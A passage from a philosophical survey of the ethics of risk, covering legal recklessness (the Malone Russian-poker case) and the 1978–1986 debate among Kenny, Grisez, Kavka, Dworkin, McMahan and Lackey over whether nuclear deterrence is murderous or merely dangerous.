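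It is less clear that "substantial" sets a separate minimum. Suppose a man fires at a stranger for fun, using a gun with one live round in a thousand chambers. Surgeons often have good reason to run greater risks, but it is hard to believe that the man should go free because a 1 in 1,000 risk is too small. If he is reckless, then whether a risk is substantial depends partly on how little reason there is to run it, so the word does not set a fixed threshold.

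Under the Code, a reckless killing is murder when the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life. Pennsylvania's supreme court had already upheld a murder conviction on similar grounds in *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946). Malone, who was seventeen, had held a revolver loaded with one cartridge against the side of a thirteen-year-old friend and pulled the trigger three times, in a game called Russian poker. The third pull killed the boy. Malone had no wish to harm his friend and said he had not expected the gun to go off.

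Condemning Malone involves an implicit comparison with the alternatives, because the Code's version of this crime includes recklessness, and recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk. The comparison is easy to miss because nobody needs a list of alternatives to see that Malone could have put the gun down with no loss to anyone. The owners of plant A would be harder to judge, since they wanted to supply a town with electricity. If they knowingly passed over an equally cheap plant with a tenth of the risk, a jury might well find them reckless after a fatal accident. To convict them of murder, it would have to find something worse, such as that they did not care at all whether the townspeople lived.

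Malone was guilty of murder only because his friend died. If the third chamber had also been empty, his conduct would have been just as dangerous, but he would have been guilty of a much lesser crime at most. The Model Penal Code covers such cases with a misdemeanour called reckless endangerment, which requires only that someone recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. This is the closest the Code comes to making it a crime to run a dangerous policy that happens to end well. Because the offence requires recklessness, a court must still decide whether anything justified the risk, which means considering what else the defendant could have done.

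## Whether nuclear deterrence was a policy of killing, 1978 to 1985

A government that practises nuclear deterrence tries to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other even after a surprise attack. Hardly anyone wanted to carry out the threat, and nobody would die as long as it prevented an attack. But it seemed to work only because people on both sides were ready to kill millions, most of whom would have had no say in the decision to attack.

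This makes it hard to classify deterrence as either murderous or merely dangerous. The bombing of Hiroshima used people's deaths as a means, while the Trinity test would have served its purpose without any deaths. A government that practises deterrence uses the threat of killing as its means, and doesn't have to decide whether to kill unless the threat fails. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny wrote that if a policy is murderous, a government must give it up, "and that is an end of the matter", but that critics of a policy that is only dangerous still have to show that the alternatives are less dangerous.

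### The argument in three steps

The case for calling deterrence murderous rests on three premises, which McMahan sets out as follows:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways a government has to threaten in order to deter.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. Deterrence is credible only if someone has a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways.

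It follows that deterrence is wrong even if it succeeds and nobody ever fires a missile.

Few of the philosophers in this debate thought a nuclear attack on a city could be right, but some uses of the weapons are easier to defend. Kenny mentioned depth charges against submarines and a demonstration shot over empty land, but he did not think such uses could frighten a superpower. Defenders of deterrence had a stronger proposal, a strike on transport, command posts and armies in the field that would cripple the Soviet state and leave most of its people alive. Kenny answered by citing a British government exercise in which planners assumed that bombs hit only five targets around the edge of London and none fell on the inner city. A book on the consequences estimated that five million people in the London area would die within two months. Kenny expected a similar strike on the Soviet Union and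 its allies to kill tens of millions.

In *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, a lecture from about 1982, the American Catholic philosopher Grisez argued that the choice of targets did not matter. He reasoned that Soviet leaders were supposed to fear losing millions of their people, so those deaths were part of what made the threat work. Double effect could not excuse them as a side effect, even if every warhead was aimed at a military target. This is convincing if the loss of their armed forces alone would not have deterred the leaders. If it would have, the threat did not need the civilian deaths.

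Ordinary cases support the principle about intentions. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) describes a man whose murder plan fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first. Most people think him as bad as a man who succeeds. Making the intention conditional doesn't seem to excuse it. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is hardly innocent just because the neighbour never does. Grisez compares the deterring government to an armed robber who is prepared to shoot but hopes the sight of the gun will be enough. Kenny adds that a condition makes an intention acceptable only when it makes the deed acceptable. A judge may intend to imprison a man if a court convicts him, because imprisoning a convicted man is permissible.

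It is less obvious why the intention is wrong. If it is wrong because it makes the deed more likely, then only its effects matter, and a deterrent intention may also prevent a war. Some writers said instead that the intention corrupts the people who have it. McMahan found it bizarre to object to deterrence because it was bad for Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, when the people who might be burned alive deserved much more sympathy. The argument can avoid comparing outcomes only if the intention is wrong in itself, on the grounds that whoever forms it has already committed himself to the deed.

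Grisez took this view even though he had no doubt that if the United States dismantled its deterrent, the Soviet Union would reduce the country and other Western nations to puppets. He still thought that everyone who shared the intention should repent and help dismantle the weapons at once. He thought nobody could compare Soviet domination and nuclear war on a common scale, and that in any case the question was what evil Americans were willing to do rather than what evil they might suffer.

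The US Catholic bishops did not go that far. In 1976 they had said it was wrong even to threaten civilians as part of a strategy of deterrence. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence might still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. In their 1983 pastoral letter, from which McMahan quotes, the bishops again rejected any intention to kill the innocent for the sake of deterrence, but they offered "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance of nuclear deterrence" and did not call for unilateral disarmament. In his later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka complained that the bishops seemed to hold three beliefs that cannot all be true: that retaliation would be wrong, that a government may form the intention to retaliate, and that nobody may intend what it would be wrong to do. He attributed this partly to their need for a text they could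 all agree on.

### When a wrongful intention prevents the wrong

Kavka himself thought the principle about intentions had exceptions. He defined a "special deterrent situation" as one in which a defender correctly and reasonably believes four things:

- He probably has to intend to harm innocent people if he is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
- The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
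- Both the attack and the retaliation would do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the attack or less.
- If the attack came anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack would kill ten million people and retaliation would kill ten million more. A government that never retaliates and makes no sincere threat has a 20% chance of being attacked, so the average loss is two million lives. A government that sincerely intends to retaliate has a 1% chance of being attacked. Even if it always carries out its threat, the average loss is 200,000 lives, counting the dead on both sides. Retaliation would be wrong because it would save nobody once the missiles had landed. But forming the intention to retaliate would save 1.8 million lives on average, and in Kavka's view it would be right.

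People usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, because it rarely has other important effects. But an intention to retaliate can deter an adversary from attacking, and if it does, there is no occasion to retaliate. Kavka calls such effects autonomous, meaning that they don't depend on anyone performing the intended act. A government can therefore strongly want to have the intention but have no wish to retaliate.

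The philosopher David Gauthier tried to avoid the paradox by arguing that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. Kavka used an imaginary offer to show that it can be rational to form an intention but not to carry it out. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but once you have the money, you have no reason to drink the toxin.

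The example also shows how hard such an intention is to form, since anyone who thinks ahead knows that he will have no reason to drink. Kavka argues that a good and rational leader faces the same difficulty, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate and so cannot sincerely intend to do it. A vengeful leader can, so here a worse person can do the right thing more easily than a better one, who cannot do it at all. It even seems that the good leader ought to try to corrupt herself, for instance by seeking influences that would make her care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka found these conclusions hard to accept and did not claim to have a satisfactory way to avoid them.

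Kavka's argument assumes that a person should do whatever has the best expected outcome when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, when people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and when the act carries at most a small risk of leading to something inherently evil. Someone like Grisez will reject this assumption because it lets a comparison of outcomes settle whether an intention is permissible, which is the point in dispute. Kavka concedes in a footnote that an absolute ban on intending wrong would block the paradoxes. His argument therefore doesn't refute the ban, though it shows what harm could follow from keeping to it.

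Kavka also had an answer to examples like Grisez's robber. In ordinary robberies the threat doesn't prevent anything terrible. He asked readers to suppose that the victim had stolen the money from the gunman, who needs it for his child's emergency operation and can get it back only by threatening to shoot. It is then much less clear that the gunman should not make the threat, though one might still hope that he is bluffing.

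### Might the leaders be bluffing?

Some defenders of deterrence agreed that nobody should intend to use nuclear weapons but denied that deterrence required that intention. The leaders might be bluffing, or might not have decided what they would do. An enemy who cannot tell will probably hold back, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation outweighs almost anything he could gain.

Kenny conceded that the most senior leaders might not intend to retaliate, since keeping the option open would be enough to keep an enemy uncertain. But he thought this made little moral difference, because to call an act absolutely wrong is to say that it is not an option. He suggested asking a defender of deterrence what he would do if the threat failed. If he would surrender, he and Kenny were morally on the same side and could go on to discuss risk and expense. If he would fire, Kenny thought him "a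 man with murder in his heart". By Kenny's standard, a leader who has not decided has already gone wrong by leaving the question open.

McMahan points out that the possibility of a bluff excuses nobody without some evidence that the leaders are bluffing. He saw no sign that moral scruples had led Reagan to bluff, and Truman had ordered the destruction of two cities after less provocation than a nuclear attack.

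Even a president who is bluffing needs other people to operate the missiles. McMahan argues that an enemy would soon find out if everyone from the president to the crews in the silos were bluffing or undecided, so the armed forces choose and train people who will fire when told to. A candidate for president also can't promise voters that he will bluff, so citizens who support deterrence authorise their leaders to intend to retaliate, whatever those leaders privately decide. Grisez likewise allowed that Reagan might have secretly resolved never to retaliate, which would be to his personal credit, but held that the public policy would still be a commitment to kill.

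Kenny's main concern was the officers. He was not a pacifist and thought soldiering was an honourable profession, so he was appalled that deterrence made readiness to carry out a massacre a mark of a good serviceman. He also thought that such attitudes would matter more in a nuclear war than in earlier wars. Britain's war cabinet had years to change its mind, but an American president would have at most the half hour that a missile takes to arrive, so peacetime plans and intentions would largely decide what people did.

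Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, doubted that the officers have the wrongful intention. He thought they intend to obey their superiors, as soldiers generally do. This distinction seems too fine for a missile crew. A hired killer who says he intends only to follow instructions is not excused if he knows what they are likely to be, and the crew knows what its missile is for. Dworkin's description better fits a clerk at headquarters, who might receive many different orders, few of which involve killing.

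### Dworkin's two machines

Dworkin himself opposed deterrence, and held that both using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them are wrong. He thought that people may defend themselves by threatening an aggressor but not by threatening bystanders. In his view, bombing bystanders is wrong because threatening them is wrong, whereas Kenny derived the wrongness of the threat from the wrongness of the deed.

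Dworkin compared two imaginary machines to separate the intention to harm from the risk of harm. One, which he borrowed from Kavka, deflects half of all incoming missiles to targets chosen in advance, and its owner has chosen Soviet cities to deter an attack. The other sends half of the missiles back to where they came from. If the Soviet Union keeps many of its missiles near cities, the two machines might endanger the same number of civilians. Dworkin thinks a government may build the machine that returns missiles, but not the one that aims them at cities.

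Dworkin asks what each plan needs in order to work. If the Soviet government moved its people out of the cities, the owner of the aiming machine would have to find them and choose new targets, because the danger to civilians is what deters. The owner of the returning machine would not have to do anything if the missiles were moved away from the cities. This second owner can foresee that civilians may die, but his plan does not depend on it. Dworkin's test is better than asking what people say to themselves, because it ties intention to what they would do if circumstances changed. One awkward result, which Dworkin accepts, is that his position would also permit a machine that deflected the missiles onto Switzerland, since Soviet civilians are no more to blame for an attack than the Swiss are.

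Kavka replied that the difference between the two owners may show which is the better person, but it doesn't show that either acts wrongly. Someone who throws a stick of dynamite out of a window to save himself may endanger people in the street. A hero might keep it in the room, but Kavka thinks throwing it is permissible. The example doesn't quite answer Dworkin's point, because the man with the dynamite would be just as safe if the street were empty, whereas the owner of the aiming machine needs people to be at the other end.

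Dworkin also argued that making someone the target of intentional harm is a special wrong. People accept the accidental deaths that cars cause, but he doubted that they would accept an institution that brought equal benefits and killed just as many people intentionally. Kavka answered that people already accept such an institution, the family, although some parents deliberately injure their children. But those injuries don't produce the benefits of families, which would be better without them. Deterrence depends on the threat to kill, so Dworkin's comparison is closer to it than Kavka's.

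### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan also opposed deterrence, but he thought the argument from intention was a bad reason to oppose it. He asked the argument's supporters whether the ban on the intention was absolute.

If high enough stakes can override the ban, a defender of deterrence can admit that the intention is bad and say that peace and freedom are worth it. Kenny had anticipated this reply, which treats the intention as "a slight and almost metaphysical evil" to be weighed against the good of avoiding war. The supporter of the ban must then show that disarmament would not have much worse consequences, which requires the comparison with alternatives that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

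An absolute ban would make the comparison unnecessary, but McMahan thinks it leads to an absurd result. He begins with duties that have exceptions. The duty not to murder is stronger than the duty not to lie, so murder is worse than lying, and anything that could excuse a murder would also excuse a lie. He infers that how wrong it is to break a duty corresponds to what would excuse breaking it. Nothing excuses breaking an absolute duty, so breaking one must be as wrong as breaking any other. Keeping the peace for forty years with a threat would then be as wrong as destroying the Soviet Union.

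He took the bishops' behaviour as evidence that they didn't believe this, since they would never have accepted the burning of cities, even on strict conditions. The same is true of the philosopher Barrie Paskins, who called deterrence immoral but wanted deep cuts in the Western arsenal rather than its immediate abolition. Paskins compared the situation to an adulterous affair with a woman who might kill herself if the man ended it abruptly.

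The bishops' caution is good evidence that they did not regard the ban as absolute, but weaker evidence against people who do, such as Grisez, who wanted the weapons gone at once. As Dworkin replied, an absolute ban also does not have to make all violations equally wrong. Firing a six-chamber revolver at a baby is forbidden whether five or all six of the chambers are loaded, but someone forced to choose should fire the one with five loaded.

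McMahan anticipated part of this. He grants that nuclear war would have worse consequences than deterrence and would show greater depravity in those who waged it. But he objects that, on the argument from intention, the two are still intrinsically equally wrong. This follows only if an act's wrongness is measured by what would excuse it, and an absolutist need not accept that. Absolutists hold that some acts are never permitted, which leaves open how wrong each of those acts is. Anscombe would have refused to murder one person for any reason, and she could still have thought it worse to murder a hundred.

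### Sinceria, Incertia and the lone bluffer

McMahan also imagined two small dictatorships, Sinceria and Incertia, to show that a firmer intention to use nuclear weapons need not mean a greater danger of their use. Both countries face a hostile nuclear power. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have read the argument from intention, so they have deliberately avoided deciding what they would do. Their enemy senses the hesitation and is more likely to attack them.

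Suppose that Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, so its chance of using its weapons is also 1%. Incertia has a 5% chance of being attacked and would retaliate half the time, so its chance of using its weapons is 2.5%. (These figures are invented, as McMahan gives none.) Incertia is more likely both to be attacked and to kill millions of innocent people. Yet the argument from intention implies only that Sinceria's policy is wrong.

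The result depends on how much the hesitation encourages the enemy. With these figures, Incertia would be less dangerous than Sinceria if it retaliated less than one time in five. Dworkin had judged that possessing the weapons without deciding whether to use them carries less risk of wrongful killing than firmly intending to use them, but he set aside the effect on the enemy. Kavka thought that for real governments nobody could say which policy carried the greater risk. But McMahan needs only the possibility that Incertia is more dangerous, since he wants to know what makes deterrence wrong.

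Kenny can say more against Incertia than McMahan's version of the argument allows. Incertia's leaders have kept the use of the weapons as a real option, and Kenny considers that already as bad as intending to use them. But he would have to condemn both countries equally, even if one was ten times as likely as the other to start killing.

In McMahan's other case, a head of state is certain that he would never use nuclear weapons, and only he can release them. His country will very probably suffer a nuclear attack if he gives up the deterrent, but the chance of an attack is negligible if he keeps it and bluffs. His officers must not learn that he is bluffing, so they sincerely intend to fire if he orders it. The policy depends on their intention, so an absolute ban on such intentions would rule it out and leave millions to die. McMahan thinks that bluffing would be the leader's duty, not merely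 permissible.

A supporter of the ban might say that only the officers do wrong, because the leader does not intend to kill anyone. McMahan replies that the leader's relation to his officers is like that of voters in a democracy to their leaders. If the leader may cause others to intend to kill, so may the voters, and the argument no longer implies that citizens should oppose deterrence. Dworkin was willing to say that the leader does no wrong, since he is not prepared to harm anyone and his plan exposes no civilian to any real danger.

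Both cases are strong evidence against the idea that deterrence is wrong only because of the intention it contains, but they do not show that the intention is harmless. A man who tries to shoot an enemy, not knowing that the gun has been unloaded, endangers nobody but still does something very wrong. So did Malone, the boy who played Russian poker with his friend, although he had no wish to kill. Intending to kill and putting people in danger can be separate wrongs. A supporter of the ban can therefore condemn Sinceria for its intention and Incertia for its recklessness, and still agree that Incertia is more dangerous.

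This reply does not explain why the bluffing leader would be allowed to deceive his officers into a murderous intention when voters may not demand one from their government. The natural answer is that the voters' leaders might one day give the order, whereas he never will. But that is a difference in danger, and McMahan went on to base his own case against deterrence on danger.

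## The case against deterrence from risk alone, 1982 to 1986

Anyone who objects to nuclear deterrence because it is dangerous has to say how dangerous it is, and compared with what. In the summer of 1982 the American philosopher Douglas Lackey tried to do this numerically. His article "Missiles and Morals" compared American policies on utilitarian grounds, by the number of deaths each would cause. He did not consider the intentions that troubled Kenny and Grisez.

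### Fifteen to one

Three years later, Lackey (1985) restated the argument in *Immoral Risks*. He compared deterrence as the United States practised it with a policy of giving up all American nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. The most likely kind of nuclear war was a two-sided war under deterrence and a one-sided attack after American disarmament. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If lives matter most, deterrence is the better policy only if a one-sided attack after disarmament is more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence.

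Suppose a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people and a two-sided war 150 million. The 1-to-15 ratio is Lackey's, but the death tolls themselves are illustrative. If deterrence carries a 1% chance of war, the average loss is 1.5 million lives. If disarmament carries a 10% chance of attack, the average loss is 1 million, so disarmament does better even though an attack is ten times as likely as war under deterrence. The two policies tie if the chance of attack is 15%, and deterrence does better if it is 20%, because the average loss under disarmament is then 2 million.

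The probability of an attack cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio also limits how much risk deterrence may carry. If the chance of a two-sided war is greater than one in fifteen, or about 6.7%, disarmament does better even if it guarantees an attack. At 1% a year, the accumulated risk would pass that limit within seven years.

Lackey did not believe that deterrence made war fifteen times less likely, so he concluded that utilitarians should condemn it. Defenders of deterrence could accept his ratio but dispute his estimate of the chances. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of Kenny's book, Lackey (1986) acknowledged that they thought a Soviet attack was nearly certain without the deterrent and quite unlikely with it. Kenny had replied that nobody knew the probabilities. Lackey preferred to argue at length that the defenders' estimates were false, which is a better reply for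 someone whose case depends on probabilities.

In the same review he criticised Kenny for dwelling on how bad a nuclear war would be instead of how likely it was. He wrote that since everyone wants to prevent nuclear war, we should compare different ways of preventing it by their chances of success. Taken literally, this is a different test from the one in "Missiles and Morals". In the example with a 1% chance of war and a 10% chance of attack, fewer people die on average under disarmament, but deterrence is more likely to prevent any nuclear attack. Someone who cares only about the chance of success would therefore keep the missiles.

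The figure of fifteen is also less reliable than it looks, because it is based on one typical war under each policy rather than all the wars that might happen. It predates the December 1983 papers on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the planet. Lackey later cited an estimate that nuclear explosions totaling 100 megatons could be enough to cause a nuclear winter. If that is right, a large one-sided attack might also kill people all over the world, and the ratio could be much smaller than fifteen.

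"Missiles and Morals" judges deterrence only by comparing it with the alternatives. By that standard, if a far more aggressive government came to power in Moscow, deterrence could change from wrong to right even though nothing about the American missiles had changed. Anyone who thinks threatening millions of bystanders is objectionable in itself will want a different argument, and Lackey tried to supply one in 1985.

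### People outside the quarrel

*Immoral Risks* no longer assumes that the right policy is the one that saves the most lives. Much of the argument concerns people whose governments had no nuclear weapons. Lackey counted five countries that practised deterrence. They had about 1.6 billion of the world's 4.9 billion people, and the other two-thirds could still die in a nuclear winter.

The usual defence of endangering other people is that everybody does it, for instance by driving. Lackey supposed that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and that American drivers killed 20,000 people a year. Driving would then take 10,000 years to kill as many people. He asked whether anyone could honestly believe that the superpowers would deter each other for longer than that without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would come sooner, deterrence was deadlier than driving.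 This argument resembles Starr's use of accident records and has the same weakness, because people tolerate road deaths partly because cars are useful to them.

Most people on a road also endanger each other about equally. Lackey adopted the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that it is fair to impose a risk on people who can impose a similar risk in return. Countries without nuclear weapons could not do that, and the nuclear powers were making every effort to keep them from gaining that ability.

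The philosopher Charles Fried had described a common pool of risk that people draw from when they endanger others and contribute to when they accept danger themselves. Lackey dismissed as frivolous the suggestion that the United States had contributed to this pool by never starting a preventive war, although it considered one against the Soviet Union in 1948 and 1954 and against China in 1964. He argued that its reasons for holding back had been mainly military and that, in any case, a driver earns no credit with other road users for staying sober.

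Put together, the argument seems to run as follows:

1. Nuclear deterrence exposes people in non-nuclear countries to a substantial chance of death.
2. They cannot expose the nuclear powers to a similar danger in return.
3. A government wrongs people if it endangers them on such terms, even to save its own citizens from an attack by someone else.
4. Nuclear deterrence therefore wrongs them.

The third step relies on a distinction between killing people and failing to save them. Lackey considered this distinction essential to any deontological view, meaning one on which acts can be wrong apart from their results. If the United States keeps its weapons and a war follows, it helps to kill people in neutral countries. If it disarms and the Soviet Union attacks, it has failed to prevent the killing of Americans. These deaths count equally in the utilitarian argument, but someone who thinks killing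 is worse will require deterrence to save more lives before approving it.

Lackey also argued against treating a chance of killing as much less serious than a killing. In his example, a dictator holds a hundred people and offers them two lotteries. In one, he draws a name from a hat and executes that person. In the other, he draws a number from 0 to 99 and executes everybody if it is 54. Each prisoner has a 1% chance of dying either way, so a selfish prisoner would have little reason to prefer one lottery to the other. If it is wrong to kill one person for certain, it is hard to see why a 1% chance of killing a hundred should be a minor matter.

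This argument does not require counting the total dead under each policy, but it may still require comparing the policies. To say that deterrence exposes Brazilians to danger, one has to say how safe they would be without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that they have a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear winter if the United States keeps its weapons and a 2% chance if it gives them up, because Soviet attacks then become more likely and more extensive. The American deterrent would make them safer, and it would be strange to say that it wronged them.

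Lackey's remark about the sober driver suggests a reply. The right baseline might be how safe the Brazilians would be if every government did its duty, rather than if the Americans disarmed and the Soviet Union attacked. By that baseline, both superpowers endanger them. Anscombe would have sympathised, given what she said about refusing to do wrong. But a Brazilian who cares about staying alive will want the 1% risk, and it would be odd for a rule meant to protect her to forbid it.

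### How much the innocent can object to

Kavka thought that the danger to innocent people counted against deterrence but could be outweighed. In "Nuclear Deterrence: Some Moral Perplexities" he discussed a Threat Principle, that it is wrong to threaten the lives of large numbers of innocent people. *The Moral Status of Nuclear Deterrent Threats* (1985) reports that he rejected the categorical form of this principle, essentially because of the consequences of obeying it. He replaced it with a weaker version that weighs the threatened harm against the expected benefit. Under this version, innocent people can object to a threat, but only a comparison can show whether their objection succeeds.

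In his later book, Kavka also answered a stricter demand from Dworkin, who held that a government must be able to justify deterrence to the people it endangers by showing that they benefit on the whole. Kavka replied that nobody asks this of other practices. Governments quarantine people with contagious diseases without showing that the patients gain from it, and allow private cars without showing that people who don't drive are better off. He thought benefits to some groups could justify a practice if they sufficiently outweighed the losses to others.

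People who don't drive are the better example, since they are in much the same position as Lackey's non-nuclear countries. They run a risk of death from other people's cars and impose none in return, yet few of them think that every driver wrongs them. But non-drivers benefit from motor traffic when they take buses and receive deliveries, and they can vote for lower speed limits. A farmer in Zambia had no say in where American missiles pointed, and whether he benefited from them was disputed. Even some of America's allies doubted that they gained. Lackey pointed to the growing opposition to American cruise missiles in Belgium and the Netherlands, and argued that Britain and France did not rely on the American deterrent for their security.

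Kavka also thought that Lackey's objections to deterrent intentions led back to the weighing of costs and benefits that Lackey was trying to avoid. Lackey had argued that intending to retaliate was morally like building a machine that would retaliate automatically. Because retaliation would be so terrible, he said, the builder had to be nearly certain that the machine would deter. Kavka answered that the builder intends at most to run a risk, and that whether he may run it depends mainly on the costs, benefits and probabilities. The attack he is trying to prevent might also be terrible, and he could then be justified in building the machine without being nearly certain that it would deter.

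Lackey himself came close to agreeing in 1986, when he described a Retaliation Machine that would cut a country's chance of suffering a nuclear attack from 90% to 10%. The country would never strike first, it would have no other way of protecting itself, and the machine would not kill many more people than an attack would have killed without it. Lackey thought many people would find it permissible to build the machine. If the attack and the retaliation each killed a million people, the average loss would fall from 900,000 to 200,000. But civilians in the attacking country, who had been safe, would now face a 10% chance of retaliation. Anyone who approves of the machine accepts that a government may endanger innocent foreigners if the alternative is bad enough.

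### Risking one's own wrongdoing

McMahan wanted an argument that was about danger but still about duty. At the end of *Deterrence and Deontology* he kept the first premise of the argument from intention and replaced the other two:

1. The uses of nuclear weapons that deterrence has to threaten would be wrong.
2. Other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong to support a policy that carries a risk of wrongdoing, especially wrongdoing in one's name or with one's authorisation.
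3. Any policy of deterrence that citizens of a democracy could support would carry a risk that someone would use nuclear weapons with their authorisation.

It follows that, other things being equal, citizens of a democracy should not support nuclear deterrence.

McMahan gave everyday examples of how people can risk committing a deliberate act, even though they can decide not to. Some people become aggressive when they drink, so they risk aggression by drinking. A man with a violent temper who buys a gun risks killing someone, even if he bought it for protection. A government that builds an arsenal only to deter may likewise end up using it in the panic of a war.

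The second half of the second premise is there because ordinary citizens will never launch a missile but can vote for a government that might. McMahan asked whether people can in good conscience protect their own lives and liberty by taking a calculated risk that someone will murder millions of innocent people in their name.

This version gives more plausible verdicts on his imaginary countries. Incertia no longer escapes criticism merely because its leaders have not decided whether to retaliate. The bluffing head of state may keep his deterrent, because he runs no risk of using it. McMahan noticed a remaining paradox, which is that the leader is permitted to bluff but his citizens are not permitted to support his policy. Presumably this is because they cannot know that he is bluffing, so as far as they can tell, they are authorising a possible massacre.

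McMahan called the argument strictly deontological because it concerns what one does and not simply what happens. It requires people not to use nuclear weapons themselves. McMahan thought morality also required them to prevent everyone else from using such weapons, but that duty is not part of this argument. Suppose that if the United States keeps its weapons, there is a 1% chance that it will massacre civilians with them and a 1% chance that the Soviet Union will do so with its own. If the United States disarms, the chance of an American massacre falls to zero and the chance of a Soviet one rises to 3%. Someone who wants as few massacres as possible would keep the weapons. McMahan's argument gives a reason to give them up, though perhaps not a decisive one.

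For the same reason, he rejected Michael Walzer's claim that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". A country without nuclear weapons cannot commit the crime of using them, so going without them is always an alternative that carries no such risk. Whatever else deterrence achieves, it is never the best way for a country to avoid committing that crime.

The objection is therefore easy to raise without any comparison, since one only needs to know that a policy might lead to a massacre in one's name. But McMahan conceded that the duty could be overridden if giving up deterrence had very much worse consequences than keeping it, and that the verdict would also depend on how great the risk was. He had made the same point against supporters of the argument from intention, and it means that he too has to compare consequences to judge whether his objection is decisive.

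McMahan's version does have the advantage of growing stronger with the danger. A government that reduces the chance of using its weapons, for instance by slowing its launch procedure, weakens his objection to its policy, but not the objection that it intends to retaliate, as long as it still intends to. This makes his version more credible, since nobody believes that all nuclear arsenals are equally bad however carefully governments manage them.

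One might still ask why it should matter so much who does the killing. In his review of Kenny, Lackey contrasted the ideal that each person choose not to be a murderer with the ideal that there be as few murders as possible. He admitted that he could not refute the first, but complained that Kenny had assumed it without argument. The complaint also applies to McMahan, who had ridiculed people for worrying about the moral health of leaders instead of the lives of victims. McMahan could answer that a duty not to murder people is a duty to those people, so someone who takes it seriously is thinking of them and not of his own record. This answer is fair on behalf of Soviet civilians but weaker for American civilians, who also have a claim on their government. *The Moral Status of Nuclear Deterrent Threats* says in a note that a government may have both a duty to protect its own people and a duty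 to spare innocent people in a hostile country, and that these can conflict even for someone who never adds up consequences.

### When nobody means to fire

Kavka distinguished deliberately risking killing from risking deliberately killing. Someone who drives a sick friend to hospital at an unsafe speed risks killing a pedestrian by accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang risks one day killing someone on purpose. McMahan's second premise is about people like the youth. But nuclear deterrence also carries the driver's kind of risk, since weapons can go off through error or malfunction. It is not obvious that the argument extends to this risk.

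The second premise covers much of what people call accidental nuclear war. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), McMahan wrote that the most likely accident was one side launching its missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack, and that false alarms were disturbingly frequent. A president who fires in response to a false alarm is mistaken about the facts, but he still fires deliberately. If it would be wrong to destroy Soviet cities after a real attack, it is also wrong to destroy them after a false alarm. An officer who launches a missile without orders also acts deliberately. The citizens have not authorised that launch, but they have supported a policy that risks wrongdoing, which the second premise also covers.

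A purely mechanical accident is much harder to include in the argument. People can explain why deliberately destroying a city would be wrong without first considering risk, but they cannot do this for an explosion caused by a faulty circuit. The explosion would be a disaster, but whether anyone had acted wrongly would depend on whether they should have run the risk. The argument was supposed to show that running the risk was wrong, so that cannot be one of its premises.

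The same difficulty arises for every merely dangerous policy. If the Trinity test had set fire to the air, nobody would have chosen the deaths. One would have to show that the test was unjustified before saying that the physicists had risked committing a wrong. Widening the second premise to say that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk causing a terrible harm does not remove the difficulty. The wider premise also applies to power stations and ambulances, and one can tell whether other things are equal only by looking at the reasons for the activity and the alternatives to it.

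Kenny narrowed the gap between accident and murder by applying the legal idea of murder by recklessness to war. He argued that a strike on a military target is murderous if it kills civilians in numbers wholly out of proportion to its goal. Lackey accepted this but noted that a defender of NATO's plans for using nuclear weapons on the battlefield could reply that a conventional defence of West Germany against a Soviet invasion would also kill a great many civilians. One should therefore compare the deaths from a nuclear defence with the deaths from a conventional one, rather than with zero. So whether a strike is reckless in Kenny's sense, and therefore murderous, can depend on what else the army could have done.

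Lackey argued that Kenny could not extend the charge of murder to the risk of escalation. Using a small nuclear weapon makes the use of large ones more likely, and using large ones would be murder, but it does not follow that using the small one is murder. Lackey still called the risk of escalation "real and morally weighty." If only acts like murder are absolutely forbidden, this risk has to be weighed, and Kenny could not condemn it outright on his own principles.

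### Two policies at a time

In his other argument, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan counted every nuclear war in full, whether or not anyone meant to start it. He compared the deterrence policy of the time with a non-nuclear defence of the United States, and nuclear war with Soviet domination. The non-nuclear defence might include stronger conventional forces, conscription, a territorial militia or more civil defence.

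The argument begins with the claim that nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination. McMahan remarked that people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule would still be free to choose death, whereas a nuclear war would give no such choice to those who would rather live. He thought the upheaval after a nuclear war would probably leave neutral countries with governments at least as repressive as those in the Soviet bloc. Above all, a nuclear war might end the human race. He accepted that most scientists thought this unlikely, but held that it was of the utmost importance that future generations exist, and that even a war some people survived would leave far fewer people living much worse lives.

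McMahan then claimed that deterrence carried a significant chance of nuclear war, perhaps within thirty years. Besides false alarms, he thought the risk came from weapons that could destroy an enemy's missiles and so tempted each side to strike first, a race for new technology, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and people's hatred of those who threaten them. In his view, a non-nuclear defence would make nuclear war less likely. It would also make Soviet domination more likely, but this increase would not be significantly larger than the reduction in the chance of nuclear war. He thought its other disadvantages, such as a possible increase in the risk of conventional war, were too small to change his conclusion.

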